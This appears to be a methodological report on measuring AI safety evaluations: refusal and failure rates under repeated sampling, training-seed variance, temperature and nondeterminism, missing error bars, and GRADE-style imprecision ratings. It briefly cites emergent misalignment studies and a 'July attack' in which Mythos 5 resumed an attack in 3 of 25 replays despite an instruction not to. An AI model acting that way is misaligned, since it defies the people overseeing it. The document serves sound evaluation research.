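Larsen's conclusion that single-response evaluations are insufficient for reliable safety assessment is right for claims about individual requests but doesn't follow for a model's overall refusal rate. Some misclassifications make the model look safer and others make it look less safe, so a misclassification rate of 7.5% puts the overall rate off by less than 7.5 points. Averaged over repetitions, a single pass gives the true refusal rate for its settings. With 876 independent requests and a refusal rate of about 83%, the standard error of a single pass is only 1.3 points.

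The majority label is also a poor summary of risk. If a model complies with a dangerous request in two of 20 responses, its majority label is still "refusal", but a user who keeps asking will probably succeed. Among the 454 combinations of request and model in which Larsen saw at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two.

Failure rates avoid this problem, and Broadwater (2026) estimated them directly in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories, and collected three responses per prompt at temperature 0 in a shallow test and 100 per prompt in a deep test. In the shallow test, the models scored from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1, and many categories showed no failures. In the deep test,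 failures appeared in many more categories, and every model had a lower share of prompts without a failure.

Chance alone would produce much of this contrast. The shallow test has only 15 responses per category. A model that fails 2% of the time has about a 74% chance of producing 15 responses without a failure, and the exact interval for zero failures in 15 runs extends to 22%. If the shallow test had reported such intervals, its results would not have suggested that any category was free of failures.

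Using few runs inflates the share of failure-free prompts. A prompt with a failure rate of 2% passes all three runs 94% of the time, but passes all 100 runs only 13% of the time. Anyone who uses three runs to count the prompts on which a model *never* fails will therefore count too many on average, however often they repeat the three-run study. By the repetition test, this is bias. It affects only that statistic, not the average failure rate from the same three runs.

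Results also depend on what counts as a failure, which more runs cannot settle. In 9,000 responses per model, Broadwater found harmful output in 5.4% of responses from Gemma 3N and 1.3% from GPT-OSS 20B, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Counting other failures to refuse raised the ratio to 11 to 1, and counting gibberish as well lowered it to 2.5 to 1. Broadwater adds that repeated responses may not be fully independent, for instance because they share servers. If so, intervals that assume independence are too narrow.

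### One trained model per condition

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new fine-tuning method makes models less safe than the old one. They train one model with each method and test each on 1,000 prompts. The model from the old method gives unsafe answers to 8% of prompts, and the model from the new method to 14%. If one counts only the prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000 ) = 1.4 points

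so the difference is 6 points, plus or minus 2.7, which looks like clear evidence against the new method.

The calculation leaves out the training seed. Assume that models trained by the same method, with different seeds, have unsafe rates that vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each of the two models then adds a variance of 4² = 16 to the difference, and the standard error becomes

√( 16 + 16 + 1.9 ) = 5.8 points

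The new method is now 6 points behind, plus or minus about 11, so the difference could be anything from 5 points in its favour to 17 points against it.

The narrower interval suits a claim about these two models but not one about the methods. It treats 2,000 prompts as 2,000 independent tests of the training, although the researchers ran each kind of training only once. This mistake, called pseudoreplication, can easily produce a false positive. If the two methods were equally safe and seeds varied by the assumed 4 points, an interval based on prompts alone would exclude zero about 64% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

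With 10,000 prompts per model, the interval is still plus or minus 11. Training five models with each method and giving each model 200 prompts would use the same number of runs but shrink the interval to plus or minus 5.7 (taking the standard deviation of 4 points as known).

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose developers first trained their system once at each of several training-set sizes, always with seed 42. The error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and the 95% interval for the change at one step, calculated over test items, excluded zero. When they retrained at each size with new seeds, the average error scores were 0.0397, 0.0403, 0.0407 and 0.0407, so the apparent benefit of more data disappeared.

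To separate the sources of variation, researchers have to train several models and test them on the same items. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act on small grid maps, divides the variance of a score into four parts: real differences between training seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps, and noise when the same agent repeats the same map. With *n* items and *k* runs of each model on each item, the earlier formula for *m* trained models becomes

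σ²(seed)/*m* + σ²(item)/*n* + σ²(seed × item)/(*m* × *n*) + σ²(run)/(*m* × *n* × *k*)

When two methods are tested on the same items, the σ²(item) term cancels in the comparison, but the σ²(seed) term always remains, and with one model per method it enters in full. Its size cannot be estimated from one model's data, as Sellam and colleagues noted. Qiu's work on shared sources includes a similar case, in which all 40 test problems came from one software project. Qiu tried to estimate the variation between projects by resampling the projects in the sample, but there was only one, and the resulting intervals contained the true score 0% of the time. Intervals that used a correlation estimated from other agents' results contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

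### How much training seeds matter

A reviewer who has only one model per method needs an outside estimate of the variation between seeds. In the invented comparison, the interval around the 6-point difference includes zero once the standard deviation between seeds exceeds about 1.9 points, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the true standard deviation is likely to be above or below that.

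Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme of many comparisons, five models that differed only in seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. This 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, the figure assumed above. Typical standard deviations should be lower, because this was the most extreme case and part of the spread probably comes from randomness in the models' answers.

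*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found less variation in unsafe answers. It compared two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. At matching stages of training, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6. The rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Some of the unsafe rates were close to zero, where there is little room to vary, so the smaller gap may not hold for a model with an unsafe rate of 14%.

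Together, these results do not settle the invented comparison. At a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the difference would be 6 points, plus or minus 5.2, an interval that just excludes zero. Standard deviations estimated from so few seeds are also very uncertain. Even with five seeds, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

The training seed can matter more than the number of test items outside safety evaluations too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a model that reasons in such a language, changing only the seed, and always taking the most likely word during testing. It reports that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Until then, the team had compared training methods as if repeating one would give the same score.

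A large effect can survive this variation. In every combination that Fraser and colleagues tried, fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to fulfil unsafe requests, whatever the seed. Results are more mixed for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds each, and scored 720 responses per model. The insecure-code versions were significantly more misaligned on both seeds for two of the models, and on only one seed for three others.

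In all three of those cases, seed 200 gave the significant result. Schreiber and Goldstein would have found emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models if they had used only seed 100, and in five if they had used only seed 200. This does not prove that the seed caused every difference, since two similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. In Llama 3.1 70B, though, the estimated effect roughly doubled, from 0.99 to 2.06 on a 10-point scale.

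Repeating only the last stage of training can also leave out much of the variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. The models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each set and two safety-training seeds for each run. The data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough (the interval for the data is 12% to 70%), but they suggest that researchers who vary only the fine-tuning seed on one pretrained model capture the smaller part of the random variation.

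How many pretrained models a study needs depends on its claim. If researchers recommend a way of fine-tuning a particular pretrained model, the pretraining run is fixed, and several fine-tuning seeds are enough. If they claim that the method works on models in general, Chang and colleagues' result means they need several pretrained models as well. In both cases, the seed adds random error that an interval calculated from the prompts leaves out. If a paper with one model per method reports "8% against 14%, *p* < 0.001", the *p*-value is therefore evidence about those two models only.

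## Temperature settings and missing error bars

Two other common complaints about AI evaluations are that the evaluators tested a model at a single temperature, often zero, and that they published a score without error bars. Neither complaint identifies a kind of error by itself, so a reviewer has to find out more about the study before recording either one as bias, imprecision or something else.

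### How temperature changes a measured rate

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score. The software divides each score by the temperature *T*, raises *e* to the result, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These are the probabilities from which it draws the word. Take a toy model that can give only two answers to a question, one safe and one unsafe. If it picks the unsafe answer with probability *q* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it picks that answer with probability

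P(unsafe) = *q*^(1/*T*) / ( *q*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *q*)^(1/*T*) )

At zero the formula has no value, and the software simply takes the answer with the highest score.

| Temperature | Question with a 30% chance of an unsafe answer at temperature 1 | Question with a 60% chance at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 79% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

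If a model has a 30% chance of giving an unsafe answer at temperature 1 and otherwise gives a safe one, it will never give the unsafe answer at temperature 0, which always selects the more likely answer. The results also stop varying, so someone who judged the study by the agreement between its runs would prefer temperature 0, even though it gives the wrong rate for anyone who uses the model at temperature 1.

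Unsafe answers can be more or less common at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. Suppose a model always gives the more likely kind of answer, safe or unsafe, at temperature 0. On a test of 100 questions, its chance of an unsafe answer at temperature 1 is 5% on 80 questions and 40% on the other 20. The overall unsafe rate is then 12% at temperature 1 and 0% at temperature 0. If the chance on those 20 questions is 60% instead, the overall rate is 16% at temperature 1 and 20% at temperature 0. Real models choose one word at a time, so their rates don't follow this simple rule, but they don't all move in the same direction.

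In a preliminary test of one model, Gemma 3N, Broadwater found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, which used other prompts, three of the four models had fairly stable failure rates between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% to about 3%. Most of that fall must come from a decrease in gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a failure, because GPT-OSS's other failures made up less than 2% of its responses at temperature 0. The four models in Larsen's study complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses, though Larsen suspects this may be because the text is less coherent at that temperature.

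Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Larsen bases this advice on agreement with the majority label at the same temperature, which doesn't show how the model behaves at the temperature its users get.

### Bias, indirectness or neither

Whether the gap counts as bias depends on what the evaluators claim to have measured. Suppose a company runs its chatbot at temperature 1, but evaluators test the same model at temperature 0 on the question with the 30% chance.

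If a paper states that users of the chatbot will get the unsafe answer 0% of the time, its result is biased. The claim is about the rate in use, and every repetition of the study would miss that rate by the same 30 points.

If a paper reports a rate of 0% at temperature 0 and makes no claim about the chatbot, its result is correct. If a reviewer then uses that result as evidence about the chatbot, the difference between the test temperature and the chatbot's temperature counts as indirectness.

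If the company also runs the chatbot at temperature 0, the reviewer has no gap to mark down. Nor is there a reason to mark down a claim that the model *can* give the unsafe answer, if it did so in the test. The absence of unsafe answers at temperature 0 would not support a claim that the model cannot give one.

One could object that the gap is always indirectness, since the measurement was accurate for its own setting and only the wording of the claim differs. This has some support in a principle behind the 2011 Cochrane tool, for which Higgins and colleagues ask reviewers to judge the risk of bias in the data as the review presents them, not as the original paper reported them. A reviewer can therefore restate the 0% as a rate at temperature 0, which removes the bias but leaves the indirectness. The reviewer can do this only if the paper gives the temperature, and one who repeats the claim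 about users unchanged also repeats the bias.

A reviewer who labels a sound measurement at temperature 0 as biased might exclude it from the main analysis, because Higgins and colleagues prefer that reviewers either restrict that analysis to studies at low risk of bias or present the results separately by level of risk. If the reviewer instead labelled it indirect evidence, it could stay in with a lower rating. Under either label, the reviewer should record the mismatch in temperature only once.

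A difference in temperature doesn't always justify a lower rating. For the three models whose failure rates Broadwater found to be stable, a test at temperature 0 is probably a reasonable guide to behaviour at 0.8. It is still safer to avoid the difference. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as is practical.

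More runs at the same temperature can't reveal the gap. If evaluators ask the toy model the 30% question 1,000 times at temperature 0, they will see no unsafe answers, and the exact 95% interval will be 0% to 0.4%. Ten runs at temperature 1 would have a 97% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. A small second sample at the temperature users get is therefore far more useful than a large addition to the first.

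### Why outputs vary at temperature 0

In practice, a model's answers vary even at temperature 0, a setting evaluators often choose in the hope of getting the same answer every time and so needing only one run per item. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when sent the same request, to tell the user about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the responses shared the same first 102 tokens (words and word fragments). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

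The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds the numbers for each request. The scores of the candidate words then differ very slightly. If the two best candidates are almost tied, the model may pick a different word, and everything after that word can change.

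Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how the chip schedules parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same numbers each time. It attributes the changes to batch size, which varies with the number of other users.

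A later experiment supports the lab. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small model twice, one at a time, and its preferred next token never changed. When they ran the texts in a batch of 32, the preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 points (0.19%). At all 62, the scores of the two leading candidates differed by less than 0.05. If there were only two candidates, a gap of 0.05 would mean probabilities of about 51% and 49%.

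This variation would not bring back the unsafe answer that temperature 0 suppresses in the toy model. The scores behind a 70% and a 30% chance differ by 0.85. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tested bfloat16, a coarser number format in common use, and 99.9% of the shifts they measured in the gap between the two highest scores were at most 0.375. Evaluators should not treat any variation they see at temperature 0 as a sample of the variation at temperature 1.

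Small differences accumulate over long texts. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of generated sequences differed in at least one place when the batch size was 32 instead of one.

The differences can affect scores as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes long chains of intermediate steps, accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 combinations. On the 500-problem MATH500 test, it was 1.0 point. When they repeated the AIME test in FP32, a number format with more digits, accuracy did not vary.

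For most claims this is random error, because a claim about a model rarely specifies a batch size or a type of chip, and the next user's request may well land in a different batch. But runs on one machine with a fixed batch size all share the same rounding, much as all runs of one model share a training seed, so their agreement does not show how much the result would vary elsewhere. Even a test that varies the batch size can miss the problem if it uses only texts of one length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that about 54% of the gaps between the two best scores shifted when they processed texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16. With texts of 512 tokens, none shifted at any batch size.

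Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts about Feynman by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar method. That method can also make outputs repeatable above temperature 0 if the user fixes the sampling seed. Repeatable output lets other researchers check a result, but it adds no information about the rate of misbehaviour, because 1,000 identical answers to one question count as one observation.

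Even this would not be enough for agents, because their surroundings can change between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes such changes from the randomness in a model's choice of words. A web page may change, a database may return a different record, or a tool may time out. Neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of 0 controls any of these.

Yuan and colleagues advise evaluators with enough computing power to make several runs above temperature 0 and report the average with error bars. They advise those limited to one run at temperature 0 to use FP32. If the claim is about behaviour in use, several runs at the deployed system's temperature deal with both problems by measuring the right rate and showing how much it varies.

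### Rebuilding a missing interval

Leaving out error bars changes neither the estimate nor its true uncertainty. If two teams each see misbehaviour in 3 of 25 runs of the same design and only one reports an interval, their evidence is equally strong.

In simple cases a reviewer can supply the interval. For a proportion *p* of *n* independent runs, the limits of the 95% Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96, are

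( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Mythos 5 resumed the July attack in 3 of 25 replays despite an instruction not to, a rate of 12%. The formula gives an interval from 4% to 30%, and the reviewer can judge imprecision from it just as they would from a published one.

When a paper gives a percentage and the number of runs but no count of cases, the reviewer can recover the count by multiplying and rounding. For example, 12% of 25 runs is three. Even from a percentage alone, the reviewer can sometimes work out a minimum number of runs. No fraction with a denominator below 43 rounds to 20.9%, so a paper that reported only this figure must have used at least 43 runs (assuming one score per run and no weighting).

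Graded scores between 0 and 1 are harder, because their variance depends on more than their mean. But the variance can never exceed *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean, so a reviewer who puts the mean into the formula for proportions gets an interval that is, if anything, too wide.

Comparisons between models often leave more doubt. Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 problems once, and one solves 80 while the other solves 70. If the better model solved every problem the other did, the difference is 10 points, plus or minus 5.9. If the two sets of solved problems overlap as little as possible, it is 10 points, plus or minus 13.7. Both cases give the same totals, so the reviewer needs per-problem results to know whether the interval includes zero.

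Reported totals don't reveal some sources of error, such as correlation between items from the same template and variation between training seeds. If the paper gives no correlation, a cautious reviewer can count each template as one observation. Unreported repeats are the worst case. A team that ran its test five times and published one run would report the same kind of counts as a team that ran it once. If the team chose that run for its score, no confidence interval would correct the resulting bias.

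An interval also has to refer to some wider population. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations on testing language models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews, makes this point about studies in which a model has classified every abstract for a particular review. Those abstracts are the whole population, so sampling error has no meaning. Intervals are useful if the researchers want to know whether one model is generally better than another, or how inconsistent a model's answers are. An evaluator who claims only that a model gave 12 wrong answers on a certain day doesn't need one.

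Printed error bars can also be ambiguous, because they may show either the standard deviation of single observations or the standard error of their average. With 100 observations, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of the safety and privacy advice that models give, reports standard deviations for the spread of responses to each question, which do not directly give an interval for a model's overall score. A reviewer who mistook them for one would misjudge the imprecision, even though the paper describes them correctly.

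### Poor reporting and risk of bias

Cochrane's methodologists designed their 2011 tool for reviewers to assess the risk of bias in a trial's results, not the quality of its reporting. Higgins and colleagues explain that poor reporting makes bias harder to assess but isn't directly related to it. A team may run a trial well but describe it badly.

When a report gives too little detail about what happened, reviewers using the tool usually rate the item as "unclear" risk. In one example, the report of a trial of drug monitoring for people with HIV explained that a data centre had drawn up the random list, but did not describe how staff allocated patients. The reviewers rated allocation concealment as unclear, because staff who can foresee the next assignment may steer certain patients towards one treatment. Reviewers also use "unclear" when they know what happened but not whether it would cause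 bias. RoB 2 has no such rating, so its users answer "no information" to the signalling question instead.

By analogy, an AI evaluation that claims to measure deployed behaviour but omits the temperature deserves an "unclear" rating, because the reviewer needs the temperature to judge whether the result is biased. A missing confidence interval does not justify that rating, because an interval does not measure systematic error. The reviewer should reconstruct the interval where possible and judge it under imprecision. If the paper gives too little information for that, the reviewer can lower the rating for imprecision and explain that the true uncertainty is unknown.

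### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Most published work on AI benchmarks lacks error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or described benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which summarises the review, the articles came from six major conferences and journals between 2018 and 2024, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that this doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so the figure may not hold for the reports that AI developers publish with new models.

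A second survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers the settings that a reader would need to repeat a test. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of these combinations, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings that the team considered essential. Some results came from leaderboards, so an evaluator may have stated the temperature in a paper that the database does not reflect. Where developers and outside evaluators both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

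Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same scoring rule. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the team's threshold of 5%. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance on short tests. Readers can't tell which ones without knowing the number of items and runs.

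Missing error bars are so common that they are weak evidence of selective reporting. Suppose 20% of all papers report selectively, and all of those omit error bars. If 84% of all papers omit them, then learning that a paper has none raises the probability that it reports selectively from 20% to only 24%.

It is more suspicious when a paper reports intervals for its minor results but not for its headline result, when it omits an interval promised in a published plan, or when the number of runs differs between conditions without explanation. In such cases the reviewer should look for other signs that the team chose its results after seeing them, such as runs missing from the logs. If the reviewer finds them, the bias comes from that selection rather than from the missing interval that prompted the search.

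### What reporting standards require

Authors who followed current standards would give reviewers much of this information. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reproduces part of the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has its authors fill in. Authors who report error bars should state which sources of variation the bars cover, such as a model's random starting values or the choice of test data. They should also explain how they calculated the bars and whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors who did this could not present an interval based on prompts alone as though it covered training seeds.

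*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for developers' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the minimum for reporting uncertainty, a report must give a confidence interval or a similar measure with each main score. Full credit also requires the number of runs. For full credit on a separate item, about how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, a report must give the temperature and other sampling settings.

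The standard lets evaluators choose the uncertainty measure, so two reports could both comply and give intervals that cover different sources of error. Its sample text reports an average of 47.3% over ten passes, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, or plus or minus 5.2 points. Another sample passage gives the standard deviation as 8.2 points. Ten passes with that much variation would give an interval of plus or minus 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points, which is nearly the same. The interval therefore seems to cover only variation between passes over the same questions, and would be too narrow for a claim about other, similar questions.

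McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations. A reviewer should therefore not rate an evaluation at high risk of bias just because its STREAM score is low. The reviewer needs the details that a good report contains, such as the temperature and the safeguards active during the test, to answer the signalling questions.

In a statistical report of February 2026, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and warns that some ways of computing benchmark scores produce invalid uncertainty estimates. NIST demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates each item's difficulty and divides the variance among its sources. This analysis needs the result for every item, so reviewers can apply it to other people's evaluations only if the evaluators publish those results as well as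 averages.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide that deals mainly with what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy was not enough and urged NIST to treat reliability as a main objective too.

The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on NIST's draft. It recommends that evaluators choose the number of items and trials by weighing statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, against cost. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. But the guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many single-run safety findings, including the attack in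 the July incident, come from such tests.

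## Why GRADE rates imprecision separately from risk of bias

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result, but whether that is too far depends on the decision the result informs. An interval from 3% to 8% is narrow enough for a company that would withhold a model if it misbehaved in more than 10% of runs, but too wide for a company whose limit is 5%. GRADE therefore sets no standard width for precision. Its users compare the interval with a decision threshold, and they do this once per outcome, for all the studies together.

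### From interval to rating

Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2011) explain the idea with an invented drug in *GRADE guidelines 6. Rating the quality of evidence*. In the pooled trials, the drug reduces the share of patients who have a major stroke by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is cheap and has no serious side effects, a guideline panel might recommend it for a reduction of only 0.5 points. The whole interval lies above 0.5, so the panel does not lower its certainty. If the drug is toxic, the panel may want a reduction of at least 1 point. The interval includes values below and above 1, so the panel lowers its certainty by one level, although the trial results are the same.

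In 2011 this rule applied only to guideline panels. Guyatt and colleagues told systematic reviewers to check the sample size first, because they did not think reviewers should decide which effects are worth having. In *GRADE Guidance 34*, Zeng, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2022) dropped the distinction between panels and reviewers. In their experience, a good review involves some judgement of importance anyway, and readers find thresholds intuitive.

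The simplified procedure in *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds: zero, for reviewers who want to know whether there is any effect, and the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the best estimate exceeds the minimal important difference, the reviewer rates the claim that the effect is important, and if it falls short, the claim that the effect is unimportant. The reviewer lowers the certainty if the interval crosses the threshold.

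By analogy, suppose a developer tests a model with and without a new safety prompt, and would adopt the prompt if it cut misbehaviour by at least 2 percentage points. In 435 runs with each version, the model misbehaves 44 times without the prompt and 22 times with it. The reduction is 5.1 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 8.6. The whole interval is above zero, so a reviewer who asks whether the prompt helps at all has no reason to lower the certainty for crossing a threshold. But the interval includes reductions smaller than 2 points, so a reviewer who asks whether the prompt helps enough to adopt lowers the certainty by one level.

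A wider interval can lower the certainty by two or three levels. Zeng and colleagues give examples from a review of steroids for sepsis, with a threshold of 0.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients. One analysis found 2.2 fewer deaths, with an interval from 4.1 fewer to no difference. They would lower the certainty by one level because the interval crosses the threshold but includes no increase in deaths. An analysis of deaths within about a month found 1.8 fewer, with an interval from 4.1 fewer to 0.8 more. They would lower the certainty by two levels because that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

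Reviewers check how far to lower certainty for imprecision against the sentence that readers will see. In GRADE's standard wording, a treatment with high-certainty evidence "reduces" deaths. With moderate certainty it "probably" reduces them, with low certainty it "may", and with very low certainty the sentence says that the evidence is very uncertain. If an important increase in deaths remains possible and the reviewer would therefore not write "probably reduces deaths", the reviewer should lower the certainty by two levels. If the interval runs from a large benefit to a large harm, lowering it by three levels is appropriate.

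*GRADE guidance 35* (Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues, 2022) describes lowering the certainty for imprecision by one level for serious concerns, two for very serious concerns and three for extremely serious concerns. It also uses additional thresholds to separate trivial, small, moderate and large effects. *Core GRADE 2* leaves these thresholds out of its main procedure because users found them difficult, and it describes lowering the certainty for imprecision by only one or two levels.

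### Optimal information size

A small study with a very large effect can produce an interval that clears the threshold and is still misleading. The 2011 guideline gives the example of a trial of the heart drug bisoprolol in 112 surgical patients. Two of the 59 patients who received the drug died or had a heart attack, compared with 18 of the 53 who did not receive it. The interval excluded any reduction in risk smaller than 59%. But the result rested on 20 events, and moving five of them from one group to the other would have made it statistically insignificant. The investigators had also stopped the trial early because the effect looked large.

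GRADE therefore adds a second check for cases in which the interval does not cross the threshold but the effect is implausibly large. *Core GRADE 2* counts a relative reduction of more than 40%, or possibly 30%, as implausibly large. The reviewer then compares the total sample with the optimal information size, which is the number of participants that one adequately powered trial would need to detect a modest effect. If the sample is smaller, the reviewer lowers the certainty by one level. If the upper limit of the interval for the relative risk is at least three times the lower limit, the sample is so far below the optimal information size that the reviewer can consider lowering the certainty by two levels without calculating that size.

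For two conditions with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of independent runs per condition is

*n* = ( *z*(α) √( 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ) + *z*(β) √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) )² / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*(α) is 1.96. For 80% power, *z*(β) is 0.842. To tell a misbehaviour rate of 5% from one of 10%, an evaluator needs

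*n* = ( 1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3708 )² / 0.05² ≈ 435

runs per condition, or 870 in all.

That figure assumes that the true rate halves. GRADE usually assumes a relative reduction of 20% or 25%, because large effects are unusual in randomised trials and early reports of them often don't hold up. Detecting a reduction from 10% to 7.5% would take about 2,005 runs per condition. The 2011 guideline allows a larger assumed effect if there is compelling prior information, which a reviewer of AI evaluations may sometimes have. Anthropic's replays of the July attack, for instance, showed a far larger gap between Mythos 5 and the other models. But the reviewer should choose the assumed effect before seeing the result, because the choice can decide the grade. In the safety-prompt example, the misbehaviour rate fell by half, which is large enough to trigger the check, and the upper limit of the relative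 risk is 2.7 times the lower. The sample is adequate if the reviewer set the optimal information size at 435 runs per condition, but if they set it at 2,005, the sample is too small and the certainty drops by one level.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. If the scenarios came from templates with ten variants each, and variants of the same template were as closely correlated as in Qiu's mathematics test, the number of runs required would rise from 435 to about 3,300. If the claim is about a training method, the relevant sample size is the number of trained models, so no number of runs on one model per method would be enough.

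Guyatt and colleagues give reasons for the check besides random error. They cite evidence that trials stopped early for benefit overestimate effects, which is a bias, so the imprecision domain covers some selective stopping as well as chance. They also argue that small groups of patients may differ in how ill they were at the start. This second reason is weaker for AI evaluations that use the same items in both conditions, since neither condition can receive easier items by chance.

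When events are rare, a wide interval for the relative risk is a weaker reason to lower the certainty of evidence. The 2011 guideline describes a review of two procedures for narrowed neck arteries, in which 16 of 1,482 patients died after one procedure and 19 of 1,465 after the other. The interval for the relative risk was wide, from 0.43 to 1.66, but the absolute difference was only 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 1.0 in the other. A reader who cared only about differences of more than 1 point would have no reason to lower the certainty for imprecision.

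Serious AI misbehaviour can be rare too, so absolute differences will often look reassuringly small. If one model misbehaves in three of 3,000 runs and another in six of 3,000, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.3. Whether this estimate is precise enough depends on how the models will be used. Over a million runs, a difference of 0.1 points means a thousand additional incidents, which a reviewer using medicine's 1-point threshold would miss.

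### Rates without a comparison

Most of GRADE's guidance on imprecision concerns the difference a treatment makes, but many AI findings are a single rate. The nearest medical equivalent is the accuracy of a diagnostic test, for which Mustafa, El Mikati and colleagues (2024) give the rules in *GRADE guidance 37*. The reviewer first sets thresholds between very accurate, accurate, inaccurate and very inaccurate tests, considering the consequences of a wrong result for the people tested. The reviewer then converts the test's accuracy into numbers of true and false results in a group of people, with intervals around those numbers. The more thresholds an interval crosses, the more levels the reviewer may lower the certainty. If it crosses none, the reviewer compares the combined sample size with the size an adequately powered review would need.

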